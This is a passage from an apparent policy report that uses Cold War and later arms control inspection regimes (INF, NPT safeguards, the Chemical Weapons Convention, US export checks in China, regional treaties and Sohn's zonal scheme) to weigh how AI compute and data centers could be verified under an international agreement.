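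Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) indicate that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting inspection in principle, and that in April Mikhail Gorbachev offered a regime that went further than Washington would accept. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) finds that the Soviets put forward no concrete ideas and often resisted American ones. Both accounts may be right, because Gorbachev could endorse inspection in general while his negotiators in Geneva fought over the details. For example, the negotiators first assumed that inspectors would count only the missiles the host chose to show them.

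In August, the United States cut its own proposal to far fewer inspections of suspect sites and dropped the resident inspectors at missile factories. The State Department denied that this was a retreat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The department's spokeswoman argued that a total ban on the missiles, which Gorbachev had accepted in July, left fewer opportunities to cheat. Other officials told the newspaper that the earlier plan could have helped Moscow spy on Western facilities unrelated to the treaty.

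Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original plan because they feared that the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's internal history, *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (March 1988), confirms that security concerns played a part. After July, the administration weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against the drawbacks of giving the Soviets the same access to sensitive facilities and private property. It concluded that something short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

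The public explanation was partly reasonable. Under a total ban, a single missile proves a violation, so inspectors do not need an exact count. But this justifies fewer visits to declared sites better than it justifies giving up access to undeclared ones, because a secret stock would be the main remaining danger once both sides had destroyed their declared missiles. The CIA's 1988 *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* concedes that the final treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no missile hidden on its territory.

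The episode suggests that governments should be cautious about using a rival's public demands to judge how much access it would accept, because a state can safely demand unlimited access as long as it expects a refusal. In the American debate, Senator Dale Bumpers argued in 1987 that Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, although Pentagon officials doubted it. The same legal question would arise with AI, since private companies own most large American data centers.

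### The agreed list of sites

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force the following June. Each side had three years to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed the number and location of the missiles and launchers, with photographs and site diagrams. The Soviet Union provided its data in four installments, the last of them six days before the signing.

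Roland Lajoie, who directed the new American inspection agency, explained in a talk published as *The INF Treaty* (Lajoie) that his teams could inspect only 133 listed activities at 117 locations in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams had access to 32 sites in the United States and Western Europe. In his *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate, Reagan said the short-notice inspections were designed in a way that protected forces outside the treaty and other sensitive facilities.

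Teams first made baseline inspections of every listed site in July and August 1988 to check the declared figures. The Americans averaged two inspections a day. They weighed and measured an SS-20 outside its canister, which the Soviets had at first called impossible. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. When a base was no longer used for missiles, they made a close-out inspection to confirm that the missiles and their special structures were gone.

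Each side could also make short-notice inspections to check whether missiles had returned, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. Closed sites stayed on the list for all 13 years. Lajoie pointed out that his inspectors could go back to a former missile base in Czechoslovakia even if, as reported, it became a sanatorium. Without this rule, a party could have declared a site empty, waited for the close-out inspection and then moved missiles back in.

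Both sides had the same quota for the later inspections, but the Soviet Union had many more sites. With 20 visits to different places in a year, the Soviets could inspect more than 60 percent of the American sites, while the Americans could inspect about 17 percent of the Soviet ones. The baseline and elimination inspections had no such quota, and they placed a greater burden on the Soviet Union, which had 1,846 missiles to destroy, compared with 846 for the United States. On the day of Lajoie's talk, 87 American inspectors were in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviet inspectors were at American bases.

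Surprise mattered in choosing among the listed sites. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) reported that a team would name its site within four hours of landing, and that the host had to take the team there within a day. The Soviet negotiators had wanted more time to prepare sites and arrange transport, but the Americans insisted that the inspections would not be credible without short notice.

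At the site, inspectors could look into any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage or a launcher. This rule suited both sides because it kept inspectors out of filing cabinets and small laboratories without giving the host a place to hide a missile. But a similar rule for AI chips would give inspectors a reason to enter most of a data center, because the chips fit in equipment racks and almost any room with enough power and cooling could contain some.

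### Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States had dropped its demand for resident factory inspectors in August, but they returned to the treaty in the last weeks of the negotiations. In October, the Soviets disclosed that one stage of the SS-20, a missile the treaty would ban, looked like a stage of the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty would allow. The Soviets had assembled both missiles at the same plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, so an SS-20 might leave the factory disguised as an SS-25.

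The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors permanently outside the plant. They monitored the perimeter and measured what came out, using television cameras, ground sensors, an infrared device that recorded the outline of each load and, later, an X-ray machine for missile railcars. They did not enter the production areas, but eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened and look inside.

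Soviet inspectors received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had produced rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Brookings finds no comparable verification problem there, but the Soviets had wanted the two arrangements to look equal, and the United States agreed. The plant still made other rocket motors, which complicated monitoring, so its operators had to separate the former Pershing area from the rest with a double fence.

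It is not clear who asked for this exchange. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the Soviets revived an originally American idea. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets gave in only in the final minutes of the talks, after realizing that the United States was not bluffing about opening its own plants. The agency's history is probably more reliable on where the proposal came from, because several departments had cleared it, while the newspaper relied on officials describing their own success. The newspaper may still be right that the terms remained in dispute until the end.

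The United States therefore gained access to the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk by opening a plant of its own that the Soviets had less reason to watch. A state that wanted permanent monitors at a particular foreign data center might have to make a similar offer. The monitoring itself would be harder to copy. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore the production line because missiles had to leave through the gate, whereas a trained AI model can leave through a cable. Guards at a data center's exits could check the movement of chips but would learn nothing about the computing. The proposal to fingerprint all traffic in and out of a data center is meant to provide an equivalent check on data.

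The United States used satellites to check for the remaining risk, that SS-20s might be kept at SS-25 bases. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and move the missiles outside for American satellites to photograph. This gave the United States evidence from bases that were not on the inspection list.

### Consent from the host countries

Many of the American missiles were in allied countries, and a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union could not by itself let Soviet inspectors into those countries. On 11 December 1987, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany that allowed the inspections. Each of the five also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, exchanged notes with the United States.

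The arrangement kept the treaty bilateral while giving the allies a say over what happened on their soil. The allies also influenced the procedures, because Washington consulted them before it presented its draft inspection rules. Lajoie later found that the five allies had slightly different ideas of what fully escorting inspectors meant, and his agency had to reconcile these before the first Soviet teams arrived. This mattered in practice to both sides, because the first Soviet team to make a short-notice inspection landed near Frankfurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*.

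Countries without missiles stayed outside the inspection system. In September 1987, the Soviets asked to inspect American bases in countries where the United States had never deployed the missiles but might hide them later. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact Would Create Most Intrusive Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance* reported that American officials objected because they feared a Soviet request to visit a base in Japan or the Philippines would cause a political controversy there and damage American interests for years. This gap could be larger for AI compute, because an agreement between the United States and China would not give inspectors access to the foreign data centers where American and Chinese companies rent chips unless the host countries consented.

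The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty lasted until 2019, when it collapsed after each side had accused the other of violations. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should take such disputes to a treaty's consultative commission early and in private, before public accusations turn into fixed positions.

### New START's quotas by type of site

New START, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, also confined inspectors to listed sites. It reserved eight of the 18 annual inspections for places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites, test ranges and repair facilities. This kept a party from using its whole quota on the other's active bases, where the host had most to protect, and left enough visits to check whether undeclared missiles were accumulating in storage.

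Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western restrictions on flights and visas prevented its inspectors from working on equal terms. The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. Both sides still had the right to 18 visits but disagreed about whether each could use it in practice. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Two months later, Mayhew and colleagues reported that nothing had replaced it.

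### Who carries out the inspections

In all these agreements, the two rivals inspected each other. Data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden suggest that this is normal in treaties between two states but much less common in treaties among larger groups. The data cover 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from an April 2026 research sprint, reports that the parties were the inspectors in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms.

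The parties inspected each other in only 53 percent of the 38 multilateral mechanisms. A body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26 percent, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an existing outside body did so in 21 percent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the same data and attributes the difference to coordination. Mutual visits are harder to organize among a hundred states than between two, and a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

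The pattern is stronger for challenge inspections. Institutional bodies account for 21 percent of all mechanisms but nine of the 13 that allow challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions tended to get access to broader areas, while states inspecting each other got a closer look at particular items. The INF Treaty fits this description, since American inspectors could weigh an SS-20 but could not search the surrounding region for another.

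Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful protector. For AI, they propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The political argument would then happen earlier, when the parties decide which patterns count as unusual. The trigger would also depend on monitoring data, which an undeclared site might not supply.

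These counts are a weak basis for predicting what an AI agreement would look like. There are only 13 challenge mechanisms, so reclassifying two could reduce the institutional share from 69 percent to 54 percent. The mechanisms are also not independent, since 99 of them come from only about 30 agreements (one analysis counts 31 and the other 33). Several of the best-known bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the bilateral figures may partly reflect the habits of those two governments. The published counts describe how states designed their inspections but do not compare how many violations each design caught.

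The two teams also gave different advice based on the same figures. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. The bilateral treaties are an imperfect precedent for this because they had two governments inspect each other. A government that oversees its own country's laboratories gives a rival no direct assurance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a new international organization built for the purpose. They acknowledge that it would have trouble hiring, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 or more.

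## When have states accepted unequal inspection?

More than 180 states have accepted nuclear inspections that the nuclear powers do not have to undergo, and Chinese companies receive visits from American export officials. An unequal proposal in the chemical weapons talks failed. The treaties that Washington and Moscow signed after 1987 gave both sides matching inspection rights, and under the INF Treaty the United States opened a plant in Utah to inspection largely so that the exchange would look equal. Looking back on such treaties, Mayhew and colleagues conclude that verification "is never one-sided" and applies more or less equally to all parties. Their conclusion describes treaties between the two superpowers well, but not the nuclear inspections or the export visits.

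### Full inspection for some, voluntary offers from others

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, measurements and inspections. The five have no such duty. The treaty's main purpose was to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and inspections to confirm that a country had none would have served little purpose in the five, which were known to have them.

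During the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, several industrialized states without nuclear weapons objected to this arrangement. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by von Baeckmann, an adviser in the agency's safeguards department, describes their complaint as largely commercial. They expected safeguards to raise their nuclear industries' costs and give inspectors a chance to steal industrial secrets or learn about confidential contracts, while their American and British competitors would face none of this.

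President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the treaty. The exception kept inspectors away from the weapons program, so the offer left the military inequality in place and addressed only the position of civilian industry, which the objectors had complained about. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

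The offers took a long time to become binding. Britain's agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1978, the American one in 1980, the French one in 1981 and the Soviet one in 1985. China was still negotiating in early 1988. All five states now have agreements, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR.

The later agreements were also narrower. The United States and Britain made everything outside national security eligible for safeguards, while France offered only the material it chose to designate. The Soviet Union supplied a list of power stations and research reactors. All four states could withdraw material from safeguards at any time by notifying the agency. Inspectors could therefore confirm that nobody had removed safeguarded material without notice, but they could not guarantee that the material would stay in civilian use.

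| State | What it offered | Facilities inspected in 1986 | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything outside national security | 3 | 1 |
| Britain | Everything outside national security | 3 | 3 |
| France | Material that France designates | 1 | 3 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Facilities on a Soviet list | 2 | 1 |
| China | A narrower selection than the US or British offer | No agreement yet | 2 |

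The figures for 1986 total nine and come from von Baeckmann. Those for 2024 total ten and come from Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on nuclear disarmament (2026), which draws on IAEA data and includes facilities that merely contained safeguarded material.

The United States lists about 300 facilities as eligible for IAEA inspection, but the agency has inspected only about 20 of them since 1981, according to White-Horton and Lane in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. By late 2020 it was inspecting just one, a storage vault at the Savannah River nuclear site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *IAEA Safeguards*. Four commercial plants were sending the agency accounting data but receiving no regular inspections.

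The kind of site inspected also changed. Between 1981 and 1990, the agency made 209 inspections at 14 American facilities, including six nuclear power stations and six fuel plants. From 1994 it made more than 600 at five sites linked to the Department of Energy, after the department began opening stores of uranium and plutonium that the military no longer needed to inspection. Most inspections in the United States have therefore given other countries some assurance that surplus weapons material was not going back into weapons. They have had little to do with the commercial complaint that led to Johnson's offer.

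The numbers are small mainly because of cost. Participants in early discussions suggested that the agency spend a fifth to a third of the effort that full inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian plants would require. It never spent even a fifth. In 1986 it spent about 900 person-days inspecting in the nuclear-weapon states and 7,400 in other countries.

*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) reports two later estimates of the resources needed for full coverage. In the 1990s, the IAEA calculated that safeguarding all civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering about 875 locations in those states, India, Pakistan and Israel would need 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the agency was using at the time.

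The agency would also have learned little from each extra visit, because a country that may lawfully make nuclear weapons elsewhere has little reason to divert fuel from one inspected power station. Inspectors could show that civilian material was staying out of the weapons program only if they covered all the civilian plants. Such coverage would be much more useful under a treaty that also banned new production for weapons.

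With so few visits to make, the agency favored advanced plants where inspectors could train and try out methods, and plants most exposed to international competition. At a British enrichment plant, for example, it developed a way to check that pipes contained no highly enriched uranium. Where possible, it rotated inspections among similar plants so that no single company carried the burden for long. Choosing plants this way let the agency address a complaint about competition with few inspections, because foreign rivals cared more about a few visits to leading exporters than about many visits to ordinary power stations.

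One of China's enrichment plants came under safeguards because Russia, which supplied it, made IAEA inspection a condition of the sale. China had no general duty to accept inspection, but it did so there in return for technology.

Von Baeckmann has no doubt that the voluntary offers helped persuade other countries to accept safeguards, and cites a declaration West Germany made when it signed the NPT. As an adviser to the agency, von Baeckmann had some interest in reaching that conclusion, and West Germany had other reasons to sign. But the offers seem to have addressed a specific objection at the right time.

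States still disagree about unequal safeguards. In 2025, a large group of non-aligned countries again called on the nuclear powers to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. But few governments have been willing to pay for the extra inspections, and Arms Control Wonk found that most states without nuclear weapons cared more about disarmament than about unequal safeguards. These states have tolerated a symbolic form of equality for decades while continuing to object to it.

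A government could make a similar offer for AI compute by listing eligible data centers and letting inspectors choose among them. A rival would need to examine which data centers the list left out. In the nuclear case, the security exception excluded the most militarily important plants, and states without nuclear weapons could accept this because the treaty already allowed the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons. A rival trying to confirm a limit on military AI would have no such reason to accept the exception.

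### The ownership dispute over chemical plants

In the chemical weapons talks, the inequality came from a rule worded the same for everyone. George Bush, then the American vice president, presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 April 1984. In his speech, printed in the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he argued that a ban would work only if members could confirm that others had destroyed all their declared weapons and production plants, and that the declarations were complete.

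Negotiators had made some progress on the declared sites. The Soviet Union had said it would consider letting international inspectors stay continuously at the sites where members destroyed their stocks. Bush welcomed this and proposed similar monitoring for production plants. He called undeclared sites the most formidable problem, because chemical weapons were easy to hide and a weapons plant could look like an ordinary chemical factory.

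For these sites he proposed an "open invitation", under which each member would open all its "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to inspection at short notice. The Soviet state owned the country's industry, so the invitation would have covered every chemical plant there. Private companies owned most of the American chemical industry, and their plants would have been exempt unless the government controlled them. Moscow objected that the proposal exposed all of Soviet industry while exempting private American industry.

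The objection was strong, and Bush's own argument supported it. If inspectors could not easily tell a weapons plant from a commercial one, a state could plausibly make weapons in a private factory. The term "government-controlled" might have covered some companies with military contracts, but it gave no assurance about the rest.

The limit had a practical basis in the United States. Admitting foreign inspectors to private plants might have required a new law, as Senator Bumpers later argued about the INF Treaty, and the government had little experience of such visits. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, found that earlier arms control treaties had rarely had much direct effect on private industry.

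Moscow probably had other reasons for refusing besides ownership. The proposal would also have opened every Soviet military site to inspection at short notice, and Bush had said in the same speech that the United States was preparing for possible production of modern chemical weapons if there was no ban. In July, the Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, said that American clarifications had not changed his government's view. The draft had created "a number of major and hopeless tangles", according to the press report *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*.

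Despite this reaction, the 1984 American proposal was still the basis of the convention under negotiation seven years later, according to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recorded that negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992 and that 130 countries signed it the following January.

### Challenge inspection in the final convention

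The final convention dropped the distinction between public and private property, so states can request challenge inspections of privately owned plants too. This addressed the Soviet objection without exempting Soviet plants.

The negotiators then had to protect those companies, and used managed access to do it. The host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property rights and searches. It may also protect national security secrets, but it may not use either protection to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way, for example by showing documents or letting inspectors take a sample.

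These rules still do not guarantee equal access. A country whose constitution strictly limits searches can restrict inspectors on legal grounds that other countries may not have. The duty to offer an alternative reduces this difference, although inspectors and hosts may disagree about whether the alternative gives inspectors the information they need.

The convention also makes a request hard to block. Its Executive Council of 41 member states has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so, so an accused country and a few allies could not prevent a visit. The team can then inspect for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

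No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, even though governments have accused one another of serious violations. This may be partly because of how negotiators thought about the procedure. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes the original idea as a dramatic last resort with a high political profile. A government that requests an inspection publicly accuses another, and it could be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

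The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests cannot show this, because accusers may have decided that the drawbacks of a request were too great. Without any requests, nobody has tested the balance between access and company secrets in a real challenge. An AI agreement that copied these rules could settle the argument about ownership on paper and still leave inspectors unsure how much they would see inside a private data center.

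### Visits to Chinese buyers of American goods

The United States also inspects some foreign companies that buy its controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, sends officials to check that a buyer exists, has the goods and is using them as it promised. American officials have no right to enter a Chinese company on their own authority. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials accompany the Americans.

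The visits are one-way because their purpose is to check on American goods. China controls entry and timing, and its officials can see what the Americans ask and examine. These terms make the visits easier for Beijing to accept but less effective as checks, because a buyer with something to hide may have time to prepare.

Passing a check lets a Chinese company keep buying from American suppliers. If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is legitimate, it can place the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American companies to export to that buyer. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would start the process of adding a company to the list if the host government had prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it could start moving the company to the Entity List, which has much tighter licensing rules. The policy gave Chinese companies a reason to press their own government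 to allow visits. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after verifying them.

AI chips are a harder test of this system. Until January 2026, the most capable Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. BIS then began to consider, case by case, licences for the H200, which is about six times as powerful. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s. This was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

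The licences required exporters to identify the companies that would use the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized outsiders from using the chips remotely. They also capped total shipments to China at half the number of equivalent chips shipped to American users. BIS could check the cap from sales records in the United States, but compliance with the other conditions depended on what happened inside China.

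A visiting official could count chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. This would show where the chips were that day, but not who had logged in to them remotely the week before. Tang and Tran consider use in China structurally very difficult to verify, because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and civilian and military work overlap.

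The number of chips also makes inspection difficult. If a million chips were spread evenly over sites holding 5,000 each (an invented figure), officials would need 200 visits to see every chip once. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges on-site inspection effective but too costly and labor-intensive for routine use. As of July 2026, BIS had a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration had asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts this would fully close the gap.

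Avellar therefore suggests saving visits for high-risk exports and using cheaper checks for the rest. An auditor could direct a live video tour, although the buyer might stage it or use AI to fake the images. Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be. This works only after the buyer has installed the chip, so it cannot track chips during shipping or storage. An unexpected result could trigger a visit.

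Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations of these location checks could place a chip only within a few hundred miles. In early 2026, Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on its newer Blackwell chips. The H200, which Washington had just agreed to license, belongs to the previous generation, so Washington may not have been able to track it easily.

China can also refuse the bargain. It has reportedly approved some imports of foreign chips only when buyers also bought Chinese ones. Tang and Tran warn that each new monitoring condition raises Chinese concerns about espionage and strengthens the case for domestic chips. The United States can therefore demand more access while its chips are much better than the alternatives, but less as Chinese chips improve. Even if the United States got all the access it demanded, inspections would cover only American exports, because BIS has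 no claim to inspect chips that China makes for itself.

### What made unequal inspection acceptable

Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, under UN Security Council demands backed by sanctions. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to what an undefeated state would accept. South Africa had not been defeated, but it gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access in the 1990s, as Mayhew and colleagues describe. It had dismantled its nuclear weapons voluntarily and wanted other countries to believe that none remained.

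In the unequal arrangements that lasted, the inspected side wanted something it could not get by refusing inspection. Chinese companies wanted American technology. States without nuclear weapons wanted assurance that their neighbors would not build them, and the NPT treats these states equally on this point. Japan does not inspect American weapons plants, but South Korea is under the same kind of safeguards as Japan.

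Whether states accepted unequal inspection also depended on the reason for the inequality. The NPT separates states that had nuclear weapons from those that did not, and export checks separate sellers from buyers. These distinctions are related to the purpose of the inspection, though countries may dislike them. The 1984 draft chemical weapons treaty would have treated similar factories differently depending on whether a state or shareholders owned them. A rule that opened only government-owned data centers to inspection would cause the same dispute, since American and Chinese AI companies differ in their ties to the state.

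Concessions to the less favored side could be modest if they addressed its actual complaint. Johnson could answer a complaint about commercial competition without opening American weapons plants. In the chemical talks, Moscow's complaint was about where a violation could be hidden, so a few token visits to American companies would not have been enough. The final convention had to make private plants subject to the same right of inspection.

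Hosts kept some control over what inspectors saw through security exclusions, shrouded equipment or official escorts. None of the lasting unequal arrangements required a major power to open its military programs while a rival kept comparable programs closed. A country with few AI chips might accept full inspection in return for a reliable supply of them. The nuclear and export cases give much less reason to expect the same of a country that can make its own chips and regards the inspecting state as a military rival.

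## Could AI compute inspection be confined to certain regions?

A state that would not open its whole territory to inspection could offer part of it, as both superpowers did in the 1950s when they proposed zones for aerial inspection. For AI compute, this would let inspectors into data centers in some provinces and keep them out of others. The closed provinces could hold undeclared sites, and an operator could ship chips across the boundary or, more easily, send computing work across it.

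### The case for a smaller zone

Inspecting only certain regions would expose less, because a government could leave out those where its armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own clusters. That would avoid an argument over the secrets in each building. It would also cost less, because there would be fewer sites to inspect. If a country had 200 declared data centers spread evenly over ten regions (invented figures), visiting each once would take 200 inspections, but covering only three regions would take 60.

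States might also agree to a limited zone sooner than to wider inspection. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), a study first prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, observed that the great powers turned to partial measures after they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. It suggested that confidence might grow once some measure was in operation, and that governments could then move to something more comprehensive. This is plausible, but it was not tested in the 1950s because no government opened any of the proposed aerial zones.

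### Three zones on the ground

The broadest inspection rights of the Cold War applied to Antarctica, which has no permanent population. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of 60 degrees latitude. Under Article VII, observers may enter any area at any time, including every station and its equipment, and may board ships and aircraft where they load or unload in Antarctica. They do not need the host's permission. American observers visited Soviet stations in early 1964, more than 20 years before the INF Treaty let them into Soviet missile bases.

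Both superpowers could accept this because they had so little to hide in Antarctica. The stations were used for scientific work, and no state kept weapons or factories there. Inspecting only Antarctica also suited the treaty's purpose, which was to keep military activity out of the region. A government that tested a weapon in its own desert would not have violated the treaty.

Central Europe was a much harder case. Adam Rapacki, Poland's foreign minister, first proposed a nuclear-free zone there in 1957. As Wainhouse and colleagues describe it, his 1962 version would have removed nuclear weapons and their delivery systems from East and West Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and reduced other forces there, with verification. A simpler Polish plan of 1964 would have frozen nuclear weapons in the same four countries, with equal numbers of inspectors from NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Governments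 adopted neither plan. In February 1967, however, 14 Latin American governments signed a treaty for a nuclear-free zone with IAEA safeguards and special inspections of suspected violations. Latin America had no nuclear weapons to remove, whereas Central Europe had many and mattered more to both alliances.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is the closest precedent for a regional limit on AI compute, because it covered valuable equipment that its owners could move. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped the tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, for example. Members had to destroy or convert any equipment above their limits. The zone included the European part of the Soviet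 Union but not Siberia, the United States or Canada.

The limits applied to equipment inside the zone when the treaty was signed. During the 20 months of negotiation, the Soviet army sent tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals. These did not count towards the Soviet total and did not have to be destroyed under the treaty. The transfers broke no rule because the treaty had not yet been signed, but Western governments complained that they undermined its purpose.

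Soviet planners had known for many months where the boundary would run. They controlled the land on both sides, railways crossed the boundary, and the treaty gave inspectors no rights on the far side. Moving a tank was also cheaper than cutting it up. When a treaty's zone is fixed in public and counting starts only at signature, the parties have the time and the motive to move equipment out.

To remedy this, Moscow promised in June 1991 to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. It said it would leave visible evidence of the destruction and would not build a strategic reserve from the remaining equipment. The pledge was political, outside the treaty, and covered only a fraction of what the army had moved. Russia, which inherited the pledge, had not fully met it by the deadline.

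NATO still gained something from the transfers. Bringing the tanks back from behind the Urals to attack West Germany would have taken many trains, which satellites could have seen coming. Distance gives no such protection against an AI model, because its owner can train it in Siberia and send it over a cable to Europe, where it works just as well. States might have local reasons to keep AI data centers out of a particular region, but an agreement to limit advanced AI would aim to restrict each party's total capability, and regional boundaries work worst for that kind of aim.

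Boundaries inside the European zone also went out of date. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set tighter limits on armor along the zone's northern and southern edges, and Russia soon wanted more armor near Chechnya than those limits allowed. The members redrew the map in 1996. A map of AI compute could go out of date faster, because developers keep building data centers in new places.

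### Sohn's zones

In the early 1960s, Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, proposed a way to limit inspection by area without telling the host which areas would stay closed. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons it held in each. After these declarations, the other side would choose a zone to open. The host would reveal the exact locations of the weapons in that zone, and inspectors would search it for anything undeclared.

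If the host declares its figures before the inspection zone is chosen, it cannot adjust them to suit that zone. It also has a reason to draw zones of similar importance, much as a child cuts a cake evenly when a sibling will pick the first slice.

Sohn's scheme also offered a way around an old dispute between the Soviet Union and the West, which Finkelstein reduced to two slogans. The Soviet Union wanted "no more control than there is disarmament", and the West wanted no more disarmament than there was control. Zones would have let disarmament and control advance together, so that a country that had given up three-tenths of its weapons would have opened about three-tenths of its territory to inspection.

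The United States included a version of zonal inspection in the disarmament plan it presented in April 1962. An inspected zone would stay open while inspectors moved on to others, and special arrangements would guard against movement into or out of a zone during a search. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on general disarmament, so nobody has tried the scheme.

The arithmetic shows why the random choice matters. Suppose a country has ten zones and opens three, drawn at random after it has made its declarations. Assume that inspectors find every hidden site in an open zone and that nobody moves anything after the draw. A single hidden site then has a 30 percent chance of being in an open zone. If the country has hidden sites in two zones, inspectors miss both only when all three open zones come from the other eight. With C(*n*, *k*) standing for the number of ways to choose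 *k* zones from *n*, the chance of finding at least one site is:

*P* = 1 − C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53 percent

If three of ten zones are chosen at random for inspection, the chance that they include a cheater's site is 30 percent when the cheater builds in one zone and 71 percent when the cheater builds in three. A larger secret program is therefore harder to hide, unless the cheater can fit all of it into one zone. If the treaty instead names the three open zones in advance, a cheater can build in one of the other seven, and inspectors will never find the site, however thoroughly they search.

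Both assumptions are generous. If inspectors had only an even chance of spotting a hidden site in an open zone, the 30 percent would fall to 15 and the 53 percent to 28. The figures would also fall if the host could empty a site between the draw and the inspectors' arrival.

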